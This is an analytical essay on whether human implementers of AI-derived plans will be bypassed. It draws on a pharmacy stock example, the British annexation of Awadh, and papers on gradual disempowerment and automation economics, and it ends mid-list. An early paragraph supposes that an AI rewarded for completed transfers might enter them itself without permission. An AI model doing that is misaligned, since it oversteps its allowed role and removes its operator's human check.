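# Slow and Error-Prone Human Implementers and the Pressure to Bypass Them

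## What a human implementer is and why failure invites bypass

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce plans that a person or an institution has to carry out. A forecasting system recommends ordering stock, or a trading algorithm picks a purchase, and whoever acts on it is sometimes late or makes mistakes. The resulting losses give someone a reason to automate the step. Whether people will keep carrying out these plans, and whether they should, matters to AI governance because the person who carries out a plan is often the last person who could refuse to.

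In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to distribute stock among its depots. At nine in the morning, the system recommends sending 400 boxes of an antibiotic from the northern depot to the southern one, where it forecasts a shortage. A stock clerk has to enter the transfer. She gets to it at three, after the day's lorry has left, and types 40 instead of 400. Sending 400 boxes that morning would have saved $10,000 in sales, and sending them a day late would have saved $6,000. The 40 boxes that arrive a day late save $600. The chain therefore loses $9,400 in sales, $4,000 from the delay and $5,400 from the typing error.

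The recommendation is an *AI-derived plan*, which is a recommendation, order or sequence of steps that an AI system or trading algorithm produces for someone to act on. The clerk is the *implementer*, the person or institution that carries out the plan, and the chain is the *operator*, which runs the AI system and wants the result. The $9,400 is the *implementation gap*, V* − V, where V* is what the plan would have achieved if carried out immediately and exactly, and V is what it did achieve. Securities traders measure a version of this gap that they call *implementation shortfall*. *Bypass* means moving the implementing step from people to a machine, with or without permission.

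Nobody observes V*, so someone has to estimate it, and whoever does may have a stake in the answer. The gap can also be negative. If the forecast was wrong and the southern depot had plenty, the clerk's lateness saved the chain a pointless journey. An operator who counts the clerk's errors only on days when the plan was good will overstate the loss she causes.

### Four arrangements and three interested parties

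The chain could divide the work between clerk and machine in four ways. In *hand execution*, the system advises and the clerk enters the transfer herself, as above. In *approved execution*, the system prepares the transfer, the clerk presses a button to permit it, and the machine carries it out. Pressing the button is an *approval step*, which counts as part of implementation only where giving permission is the person's remaining share of the work. In *checked execution*, the machine acts without a person's approval, but a program blocks any transfer that breaks a fixed rule, such as a limit of 500 boxes. In *unattended execution*, the machine acts without any person or program checking the transfer first.

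Each step toward unattended execution removes some delay and some typing errors, but also removes a person who might have known, for example, that the southern depot was full. An automatic check catches only the problems its author thought of. The danger from the rest is a *tail loss*, a rare and very large loss that can accumulate before anyone looks.

The operator has a reason to move toward bypassing the clerk because doing so saves her wages and recovers what is lost to her delays and errors, though the operator also bears the losses if the machine goes wrong. Competition can add to the pressure. If a rival chain has already automated the step, it ships in the morning and wins the customers, so keeping the clerk costs the first chain more than it did last year, although she is no worse at her job. The AI system could in principle have a reason too. If training has rewarded it for completed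 transfers and it has some way to enter one itself, it could bypass the clerk simply to complete the task, without any further ambition. Unlike the operator and the competitor, which can authorize their own bypasses, a system that did this on its own account would be acting without permission.

### Collaborators and empire

The idea that a failing go-between invites its own removal comes from the history of empire. In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson argued that a handful of European officials had managed to control the large societies of Africa and Asia by relying on local collaborators. *Cooperation and Empire* (Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues) summarises his theory as the claim that local people, by working with the colonial state, helped to create, sustain and eventually dissolve empires. *Informal Empire* (Attard, 2022) describes collaboration as the concept that made two kinds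 of empire workable in Robinson's account, formal empire, in which the imperial power annexed territory, and informal empire, in which it had influence without sovereignty. This is close to the distinction between *direct control*, carrying out the acts oneself, and *indirect control*, getting results through another party's institutions. Colonial governments often used indirect control even inside annexed territory, because no empire could send out enough governors and tax collectors to do the work.

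Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, sought to explain when a ruler gives up on indirect control. They held that Britain kept its supremacy by informal means where it could and by annexation where it had to. For Britain to use its power on a region, local governments had to "fail to provide satisfactory conditions" for trade or strategy and be weak enough for Britain to act. On this account, an intermediary can fail for years and keep its place if removing it would be too difficult.

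This leads to the idea of an *incompetent-intermediary trigger*, which is an intermediary's real or alleged failure to deliver that the stronger party treats as the reason to replace indirect control with direct control. The definition includes alleged failures because historians dispute the cases. Robinson and Gallagher argued that Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 reluctantly, because disorder there endangered the Suez Canal. Hopkins argues in *The Victorians and Africa* that later research does not support this account and that the causes lay in Britain.

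Bührer and colleagues criticise Robinson's theory for drawing too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised and for looking mostly at elites. They prefer the word "cooperation", partly because intermediaries had their own goals and some power to bargain for them. In Hyderabad, a large state in southern India, the ruler wanted British troops for his wars against Indian rivals, and the British supplied them to gain a role in regional politics. The British used the troops to control him only once he depended on them. Bührer and colleagues also observe that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it by violence, so it could respond to failure by putting more pressure on intermediaries instead of replacing them. An operator has a milder form of the same option when it sets time limits on the clerk's work instead of automating it.

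### The annexation of Awadh

Awadh, which British writers spelled Oude or Oudh, was a kingdom in northern India with its capital at Lucknow. In 1801 its ruler signed a treaty with the East India Company, the trading company that governed British India, and gave up half his territory. The Company promised to defend the rest against foreign and domestic enemies. The ruler promised to govern it for the good of his subjects and to follow the Company's advice, which his own officers would implement.

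The Company disliked the results for the next fifty years. Lord Bentinck, its Governor-General, told the king in 1831 that the British would take over the administration if the abuses continued, and London later authorised him to do so. In 1847 Lord Hardinge, a later Governor-General, gave a new king, Wajid Ali Shah, two years to reform. William Sleeman, the Company's Resident, or representative, at Lucknow, then toured the kingdom to see its condition for himself.

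In *A Journey Through the Kingdom of Oude, in 1849-1850*, Sleeman describes a king who he believed read no petitions from his subjects or reports from his officers. The great landholders kept about 250 mud forts and 100,000 armed men, whom they used to fight one another or the government and to plunder the neighbourhood. Sleeman concluded that every attempt to make the king's government do its duty had failed. He wanted the Company to run the administration, fill its posts mostly from the educated classes of Awadh, and pay all the surplus revenue to the royal family and its dependants. He thought at least nine-tenths of the people would welcome this if the new system was simple enough.

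*Lord Dalhousie's Administration*, a Victorian account that favours the annexation, describes what followed. James Outram became Resident in 1854 with orders to find out whether anything had improved since Sleeman's tour. He reported that nothing had improved and nothing would. Lord Dalhousie, by then Governor-General, proposed that the Company permanently take over the whole administration while the king kept his sovereignty, and he explicitly advised against annexation. Two members of his council wanted to go further and two did not. The question went to London, where the Company's directors and the cabinet overruled Dalhousie and ordered him to annex. In 1856 Outram asked the king to sign a treaty transferring the government. The king wept, laid his turban in Outram's lap and refused. The British then annexed Awadh by proclamation.

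### Three readings of a failure

Perhaps the king's government was simply as bad as the Residents wrote. Decent evidence supports this *genuine failure* reading. Sleeman and Outram were both known as friends of the Indian states, yet both came to the same conclusion. Officials had also tried reform from within by moving many districts from tax collection by contractors to collection by appointed managers, but Sleeman saw the same extortion under both.

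Establishing a genuine failure would require a substitute who does better under the same demands, on a measure fixed beforehand. The Company's rule over the half of Awadh it took in 1801 comes close to providing that comparison. By Sleeman's figures, the territory's revenue rose from about 13.3 million rupees at the time of the treaty to 21.2 million in 1846–47, and the private armies there had disappeared. But revenue and disarmament were what the Company wanted from a province, and they are weaker evidence of how its people lived. The witnesses also all worked for the Company, which stood to take over the rest of Awadh.

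The Company did much worse with the other half at first. Mukherjee (1980), in *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, shows that its revenue officers assumed landholding in Awadh worked as it did in the neighbouring provinces, and had neither the time nor the experience to check. They set taxes far too high in many areas and nearly halved the holdings of the talukdars, the great landholders. The talukdars and their peasants depended on each other, and in 1857 they rose together, after the Company's own Indian soldiers, many of them from Awadh, had mutinied. *Lord Dalhousie’s Administration* attributes the revolt to landholders taking advantage of a thin garrison. That may explain when they rose, but it does little to explain why the peasants fought beside them. Sleeman's forecast was never fairly tested, because London took the throne and the surplus that he would have left to the royal family.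 Even so, the new implementers plainly lacked knowledge that the old ones had.

The *induced failure* reading is that the overlord's own demands broke the intermediary. The process can be traced almost step by step in Awadh. British troops protected the ruler from his subjects, so he had less need to govern them tolerably. Dalhousie conceded this, writing that without those troops the people would long since have freed themselves. The troops also helped to collect the revenue, and by 1823 the Company admitted that this had often put them in the service of "injustice and extortion". It therefore insisted on investigating each request for troops and began to refuse. The king's ministers disliked the scrutiny and built up their own army, which had about 60,000 men by 1831, far above the treaty's limit. The soldiers were badly paid and lived off the villages. That army then became one of the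 most damaging points in the case for annexing the kingdom.

A failure was induced by conditions if the same implementer's results recover when the demands ease or support returns. Awadh provides only a muddled test of this. Saadat Ali Khan, who signed the treaty of 1801, found an empty treasury and left 140 million rupees in it when he died in 1814, so the treaty did not doom every ruler who lived under it. But he was an able man, and he could use British troops freely, which his successors could not. British sources also disagree about whether he succeeded. Sleeman treats the hoard as proof of prudence, while *Lord Dalhousie's Administration* treats it as proof that he cared little for his promise to his subjects.

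The native guards of colonial Africa are a clearer example. Colonial governments used them for policing and organising forced labour. Bührer and colleagues report a comparison by the historian Alexander Keese, who found that the guards often served far from home, on poor pay, under European superiors who rarely supported them. He traced their extortion and violence to those conditions.

The remaining explanation is *pretext*, meaning that the stronger party wanted direct control anyway and used the failure as an excuse. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) states the general suspicion that imperialism never lacks justifications where power is unequal. Bührer and colleagues add that local corruption became the main justification for intervention in Asia and later in Africa. The timing in Awadh suggests pretext, because Lord Wellesley, Governor-General at the time of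 the 1801 treaty, pronounced exclusive Company administration the only real remedy before indirect control under that treaty had any chance to fail. Money was also a factor. Dalhousie objected to Sleeman's plan for the surplus revenue because he wanted part of it for the rest of British India.

However, the Company had London's permission to take over from 1834 and did not use it for more than twenty years, which suggests that it was not looking for an excuse. The decision depended on performance only if the stronger party set a standard in advance and meeting it would have stopped the takeover. Hardinge's two years were a vague offer of this kind. The king came nowhere near taking it up, so nobody can know whether the British would have kept their side.

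In Awadh, all of these readings are probably true in part. The misrule was real, and the Company's terms made it worse. Even at its worst, the failure supports replacing the king's administrators, which is as far as Sleeman and Dalhousie went. It does not by itself support abolishing the throne, so that step must have had some other motive.

The pharmacy clerk illustrates the same distinction. If she is careless, a careful colleague at her desk will do better. If she receives 300 recommendations a day through a screen that sorts them badly, the colleague will do no better, but a lighter load or a better screen will help them both. If the chain decided to cut her job before anyone counted her errors, neither result will change that decision.

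### Where the analogy stops

In Awadh, both the king and the Company had a will and interests. The king had a treaty, an army, a dynasty and his own reasons for what he did. In *Collaborators and Empire*, Fisher (2016) notes that collaborators' motives ranged from willing to coerced, and that imperial elites and the collaborators' own communities often had conflicting attitudes towards them. The Company gave the advice, judged the results, commanded the troops and stood to collect the revenue.

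Most AI deployments divide those powers. The system makes the plan, and the operator judges the result and chooses who carries it out. The stock system gains nothing comparable to a province when the clerk is replaced. Unlike the Company, the chain already owns the step and can reassign it without breaking a treaty, although the clerk may still have a grievance and a contract. The chain can also take the step back from the machine fairly easily, as long as someone on staff still knows how to do it. Empires also moved in both directions, but more slowly. Gallagher and Robinson describe India passing from informal to formal association with Britain and back again, which took most of two centuries.

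The comparison with Awadh is closer in some cases. A hospital, regulator or ministry that implements an AI-derived plan has its own authority, so the operator cannot simply reassign its work. A firm that measures how often human staff make mistakes, and also sells the system that would replace them, is in roughly the Company's position, because it judges the staff and would gain from replacing them. And if an AI system took over a step that its operator had reserved for a person, the operator would no longer be making the choice, which would remove the main difference from Awadh.

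## The case that failing implementers will be bypassed

The British accused the king of Awadh of misrule before they replaced his officers. Researchers who expect machines to replace human implementers need no such accusation. On their account, an implementer can work as well as ever and still lose the job, because failing only means doing worse than the available machine, and the machines keep improving. The argument runs as follows:

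1. AI systems produce better plans, so prompt and exact execution is worth more.
2. People carry out plans about as fast and as accurately as they did before.
3. The implementation gap therefore costs more each year, although the implementer has not changed.
4. An operator that gives the step to a machine recovers most of that cost.
5. Its rivals lose business until they do the same.

### Gradual disempowerment

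*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines become the more competitive choice for one task after another. This could happen without AI systems seeking power or seizing control, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure. Implementation is only part of the paper's subject. In one passage, quoted in the reply essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, politicians still formally make the decisions while AI systems advise them, draft the legislation and do much of the work of implementing it.

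David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He believes that governments have treated people tolerably because they depended on them. The later rulers of Awadh, kept in power by British troops, fit this pattern. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that each time an institution bypasses people, it loses some of its capacity for judgement, until nobody has the expertise to contest the machines' decisions.

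Bypass differs from disempowerment, however. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Permanent disempowerment requires that they lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. A pharmacy chain that automates its stock transfers, but could return them to a clerk next month, has taken a reversible step. The prediction that failing implementers will be bypassed could therefore be right even if the larger prediction of disempowerment is wrong. The larger prediction is also hard to test at present. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

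### Why the human step becomes the bottleneck

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern distinguishes a *tool AI*, which only supplies information for people to review and act on, from an *agent AI*, which acts by itself. Gwern expects operators to prefer agents for economic reasons unless the agents are "considerably worse". One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a person accounts for half the time a trading algorithm takes to act, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

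Suppose the pharmacy chain's old system took six hours to produce a forecast and the clerk took another six to enter the transfer. A new system produces the forecast in one hour. The clerk's share of the delay rises from a half to six-sevenths, so any manager who wants a faster process will now try to speed up her step first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, concludes that once software can repair a flaw almost instantly, waiting for a person's approval only slows the repair, so operators will stop waiting. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, reaches a similar result for an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. The economy automates everything that growth depends on, and only some inessential work may remain for people. In other economic models, the remaining human steps gain value instead.

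Human implementers can be bypassed for their errors as well as their slowness. In advanced chess, where players may consult a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a misclick. Chess suits the argument well because its rules are fixed and the winner is clear. Gwern also cites aviation, where human error now causes most accidents, and questions whether pilots still make flying safer on balance. That evidence is weaker because accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

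The claim that people's performance stays the same may be optimistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which prolonged use of automated systems weakened people's skill and attention. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. This matters most in approved execution, where approving requests is the clerk's only task. Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee AI agents, because the agents can take wrong actions that are harmful or irreversible. They want developers to design the systems around what a human overseer needs.

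As the AI improves, people may have to work a larger share of cases to stay competent. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model in which people learn from handling the AI's failures and lose skill with each case they do not work. The share of cases they must work to keep their skill constant is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ and the AI fails on one case in ten, people must work half of all cases. If it fails on one in a hundred, they must work 91%. The effect disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

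Motivating people to check the AI's work also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a result by Bastani and Cachon about workers whose pay depends on accuracy. Suppose the chain pays the clerk a bonus for every transfer that turns out right, and checking a transfer properly takes a dollar's worth of effort. If the system errs once in 100 transfers, checking raises her chance of the bonus by at most one percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $100. The chain also pays it on nearly every transfer, because most are right without her. At one error in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $1,000. Paying for accuracy alone will not work, but the paper proposes a payment scheme that keeps people working at a finite cost even when the AI is almost perfect, so the problem doesn't necessarily rule out the human step.

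### A break-even condition

A simple formula can show when bypass pays. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. One way of carrying out a plan, by hand or by machine, is worth

V* × (1 − e) × exp(−dt) − c − pL

V* is again the value of perfect execution, e is the share of that value lost to errors, and t is the delay in days. The plan's value decays at a rate of d per day, so exp(−dt) is the fraction left after the delay. The cost of execution is c, and pL is the expected tail loss, the probability p of a disaster times its size L.

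Suppose a plan is worth $100 and loses 3% of its value each day it is delayed. A human clerk loses 5% to errors, takes two days and costs $4, which leaves about $85.50. A machine loses 8% to errors but acts at once and costs 50 cents, which leaves $91.50 before counting any rare, very large losses. The machine loses $3 more to errors but still comes out about $6 ahead, because acting at once saves $5.50 and its lower cost saves $3.50.

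The machine is therefore the better choice unless its expected loss from rare disasters exceeds the clerk's by more than about $6 per plan. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 plans, it would have to cost more than about $60,000, or 600 times the value of a single plan, to make the clerk the better choice. Nobody could estimate such a risk from a few months of smooth operation.

Most of the machine's lead depends on how quickly the plan loses value. If it loses only 0.5% a day, the lead shrinks from $6 to about $1.50, and a fairly small tail loss would cancel it.

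The formula also shows a gap in the argument, because better planning makes the machine's errors more expensive, not just human delays and errors. With the original numbers, raising the plan's value from $100 to $1,000 increases the machine's lead from $6 to about $29. If the machine lost 12% to errors instead of 8%, it would still lead by $2 on the $100 plan because it is cheaper, but the clerk would lead by about $11 on the $1,000 plan. Better plans strengthen the case for bypass only where the machine preserves a larger share of a plan's value than the person does.

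### When others pay for the disaster

In practice, some of the tail loss may fall on customers, lenders, other firms or the public, though the calculation so far has assigned all of it to the operator. Suppose the machine's expected tail loss is $20 per plan and the operator bears a tenth of it. The operator then counts only $2 and values the machine route at $89.50, which is $4 more than the clerk. When everyone's losses are counted, the machine route is worth $71.50, which is $14 less than the clerk. If the operator bears a tenth of the loss, bypassing the clerk is profitable for the operator until the expected tail loss reaches about $60 per plan, ten times the level at which it stops being worthwhile overall.

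*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the same kind of mismatch for a different loss, the spending of laid-off workers. A firm that automates a task saves s in costs, but the laid-off worker buys less, and the N firms in the sector together lose ℓ in sales. Each firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate k, so a firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. The firms would do best together if each automated only (s − ℓ)/k.

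Suppose a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. If laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and people spend half their income in the sector, each automated task costs the sector $35 in sales. A firm with nine competitors loses only $3.50 of that, so it automates nearly twice as much as it would if the firms decided together. A monopolist loses the full $35 but still automates, because the saving is larger.

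If the loss from a rare disaster fell evenly on ten firms, it would distort their choices in the same way. But the lost sales in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model are steady and visible, and the firms automate too much despite seeing the damage perfectly. Operators facing a rare disaster may also underestimate their own share of the loss.

### A threshold beyond which the AI does better alone

Most of the argument so far is about delay and cost. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) leave both out and compare only the quality of decisions. They find that, under one assumption about how people use advice, a good enough AI system makes better decisions alone than a person makes with its help.

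In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI system each have noisy evidence about an unknown quantity, such as the number of boxes that the southern depot will need. The *precision* of evidence is the inverse of its variance. It is τ₀ for what everyone knows in advance, τH for the person's evidence, and τA for the AI's evidence. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A decision's score is its squared error, so lower is better.

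The assumption is *correlation neglect*, which people have shown in experiments. The person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of her own knowledge, even though both draw partly on the same facts. If the clerk has read the weekly sales report and the forecast already uses it, she counts the report twice. Her expected loss with the AI's help is then 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA. The AI's loss without her is 1/(τ₀ + τA). Amin and colleagues prove that the AI does better alone exactly when its precision exceeds

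[τH − 2λτ₀ + √((τH − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτH(τ₀ + τH))] / 4λ

This threshold falls as the overlap rises, because a person who knows mostly what the AI knows has little to add and more to count twice. For a worked case, set τ₀ and τH to 1 and the overlap to a quarter. The threshold is then about 2.56, and the expected losses on either side of it are:

| Who decides | AI precision 2 | AI precision 3 |
|---|---|---|
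| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | 0.313 | 0.260 |
| Person with AI, counting it once | 0.304 | 0.245 |

At a precision of 2, even the person who double-counts improves on the AI. At 3, her double-counting does more harm than her knowledge does good. A person who counts the shared evidence only once stays ahead in both columns, and no threshold exists for her, because she still knows something that the AI does not. The threshold therefore rises as people use AI better. Amin and colleagues suggest training, and interfaces that separate what is new in a recommendation from what the person already knows. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a related human error and finds that whether better AI improves the joint result depends partly on how workers misperceive what AI can do.

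When the overlap exceeds one half, a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse. This is a version of the induced failure that Awadh suffered, since the operator supplies advice that causes mistakes and may then use those mistakes as a reason to replace the person who followed it. When the overlap exceeds three-quarters in the worked case, teamwork never helps, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

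Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. In their model, though, automation can still be avoided, because the AI's precision cannot rise above what the evidence available to it supports. If the clerk can see that a depot is full and the system has no data on shelf space, the system's precision may level off below the threshold. But careful use of AI protects the clerk less than a reader might infer from the table. At a precision of 3, she reduces the loss only from 0.250 to 0.245. An operator that also counts two days of delay and her wages could easily decide that so small an improvement is not worth it.

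### What the argument depends on

One impatient operator is enough to cause a bypass, even without competitors. The break-even formula doesn't include rivals, so a monopolist with a slow clerk would make the same calculation. The AI system may also recommend the bypass. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if an operator asks an AI system for the best plan given the operator's resources, the plan will probably use the AI system, because it is one of those resources. The operator can still refuse, but the suggestion to bypass people would come as ordinary advice.

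Competition matters for operators that would rather keep people. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". His remark shows what one operator expected of other companies, but it is little evidence of whether machines could do the work as well. In the basic version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each firm automates the same amount whatever the others do, so no firm has to follow another. Competition does harm in that model by spreading the losses so widely that each firm can ignore its share.

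Rivals may not force full automation at first either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. If the rival pharmacy chain is faster because its clerk has a better assistant, the first chain can buy the same assistant and keep its clerk.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition is strong enough to disempower everyone, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies. If their AI systems are truthful, leaders will see the danger coming and can agree to avoid it. The essay adds that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair reply to the claim that heads of state and of AI companies will lose control,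 but it applies less well to a stock clerk, because thousands of employers have no similar way to agree to keep her. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, voluntary agreements between firms fail because each firm gains by breaking them, and only a tax on automation corrects the excess automation.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people organise, resist and change the rules when a technology threatens them. In the break-even formula, a strike or a lawsuit raises the machine's cost, and a ban rules out using the machine. Jedlička gives good reason to expect such resistance, but whether it would outweigh the savings depends on the case.

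The argument depends on the assumption that every departure from the plan is a loss, so it is weakest where plans are often wrong. Suppose one plan in ten is a mistake that would cost $150 if carried out, and the clerk stops half of the bad plans and none of the good ones. She saves an average of $7.50 per plan, which is more than the machine's $6 advantage. If only one plan in a hundred is bad, she saves an average of 75 cents per plan, which is less than that advantage.

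## The case that implementers will stay, or should

A clerk who stops bad plans may be worth keeping even when a machine is faster. Other arguments against bypassing people lead to one of two conclusions. The first is a prediction that people will go on carrying out plans because machines will not be able to take over every step. The second is that operators could bypass people but would be wrong to, often because the operators caused the failures they want to fix.

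### Weak links and O-rings

In a *weak-link* model of production, every task is essential, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Yᵢ is the amount of task i, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Because σ is below one, output cannot exceed the amount of the scarcest task, even if machines supply all the others without limit.

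Suppose a firm has only two tasks, planning and execution, each at 100 units, and σ is one half. Output is then 50. Improving planning tenfold raises output to 91, and unlimited planning raises it only to 100. As planning improves towards that limit, the output added by one more unit of execution rises from a quarter of a unit to one unit, so the person doing the execution becomes up to four times as valuable at the margin without working any differently.

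The economist Michael Kremer made a similar point about quality in 1993 with his *O-ring* model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched task spoils the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

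*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that because a worker's time is limited, a machine that takes over one of her tasks lets her spend longer on the others and do them better. For example, a hypothetical clerk divides her day equally between counting stock and entering transfers. The quality of each task is the fraction of the day she spends on it, and the day's work is worth $1,000 times the product of the two qualities. On her own she produces 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $250. If a machine counts stock at a quality of 0.5, the same as hers, she can spend the whole day on transfers and raise their quality to 1, which doubles the output to $500.

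The table compares keeping her for the transfers with giving both tasks to machines, which cost nothing here and are equally good at each.

| Machine quality | Clerk and machine, after her wage | Machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $300 | $250 |
| 0.6 | $400 | $360 |
| 0.7 | $500 | $490 |
| 0.8 | $600 | $640 |

The clerk keeps her job until the machines reach a quality of about 0.72, then loses it all at once, even though the machines improve smoothly. But if they improve at counting and stay at 0.5 on transfers, her position is much stronger at a counting quality of 0.9 than it was at the start, because the chain makes $700 with her and $450 without her.

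Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that several tasks can suddenly be automated together, and that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, forecasts that add up the risk to each task separately overstate job losses.

### Whether a valuable step is a safe one

A weak link is also the one an operator most wants to strengthen, and replacing the person is one way to do it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine produces at least as much per dollar as the worker. If a clerk's wage rises because her work has become scarce, a less productive machine can replace her. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks next in line for automation are, on average, those where labour is expensive. They need this assumption to measure past automation, so it isn't evidence that expensive tasks are automated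 first, but a prediction that implementers are safe from replacement would require the opposite assumption.

Jones and Tonetti's historical results also suggest why operators keep automating. When a firm switches a task from a worker to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch gains nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figures are preliminary, and they come partly from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms automated in each year, a method the economists call "heroic".

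Even this model predicts a delay, not a permanent place for people. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will happen sooner than even the fastest scenario predicts. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that the share of tasks done by people shrinks slowly in the long run, even where automation eventually becomes complete. But wages stagnate in its model, so people can remain in production for a long time without becoming expensive.

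A human step can also disappear because of the steps around it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study work in which an AI system performs several steps in a row and a person checks only the last result. Suppose an AI system chooses which stock to move, a clerk enters the transfer, and the system books the lorry. The clerk needs six minutes to check any piece of AI work, and the AI must redo whatever fails. The AI succeeds nine times in ten at choosing stock and at booking the lorry, but only seven times in ten at entering transfers, which takes the clerk three minutes by hand.

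The clerk is better than the AI at the transfer, but she saves time by letting the AI do it. If the transfer were the only step, she should do it herself, because checking the AI's attempts until one succeeds would take her 8.6 minutes on average. But the AI also does the other two steps, so if she does the transfer, she has to check the AI's work once before it and once after, and the whole job takes her 16.3 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and she checks once at the end, the job takes her 10.6 minutes.

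Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on the use of Anthropic's AI models. AI is more likely to perform the same kind of step in occupations where it also performs the neighbouring steps. The evidence is indirect, because they used a GPT model to put each occupation's steps in order. Still, it weakens the prediction that people will keep whatever they do best. People are more likely to keep steps that are next to other steps done by people.

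Vendors can add to the pressure to bypass human implementers. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models a developer who demonstrates a machine in public before licensing it. The demonstration makes human work seem less meaningful, which reduces its value and creates demand for the machine even where the machine does more harm than good.

A high price alone therefore doesn't protect the human step. That step lasts where machines remain bad at it for a reason money can't quickly remove, such as a physical obstacle or a legal requirement.

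### Slow institutions and liability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, mainly because firms and institutions have to change how they work before they can use it well. They expect the spread to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect much human work to consist of controlling AI systems, which would keep people involved but shift many of them from hand execution to approved execution.

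Law can slow bypass further. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, lists rules against automating the work of lawyers and judges among the bottlenecks it leaves out. Liability can also slow bypass, though less directly. A pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug can lose her licence, so a firm that removes her takes on a risk she used to share. The stock clerk has less of this protection because her employer usually pays for her mistakes anyway.

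Both kinds of protection can weaken. Once a machine has a better safety record than people, a firm may face lawsuits for not using it. A firm can also satisfy the law by keeping a person to sign whatever the machine produces. That person stays mainly to take the blame but would still be counted as a human implementer.

### Failure without a permanent takeover

*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) shows why a stronger party that loses patience with an intermediary might take over temporarily and repeatedly, rather than for good as the incompetent-intermediary trigger assumes. In the paper's model, a government wants to prevent riots in a region where a local ruler is better placed to do so. In each period it either leaves the job to him or intervenes. The job takes effort he would rather avoid, and the government cannot observe that effort, so after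 a large riot it cannot tell whether he was idle or unlucky.

The government does best when the ruler works hard, worse when it intervenes, and worst when he is idle. If the two dealt with each other only once, he would have no reason to work and the government would take over. Because they deal with each other repeatedly, they can do better, and after the first intervention they alternate between two phases:

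1. The government leaves the ruler in charge, and he works hard, as long as no riot exceeds a certain size.
2. After a larger riot, the government intervenes with more force than restoring order requires. In each later period, the intervention either continues or ends, with a fixed probability, and then the ruler takes charge again.

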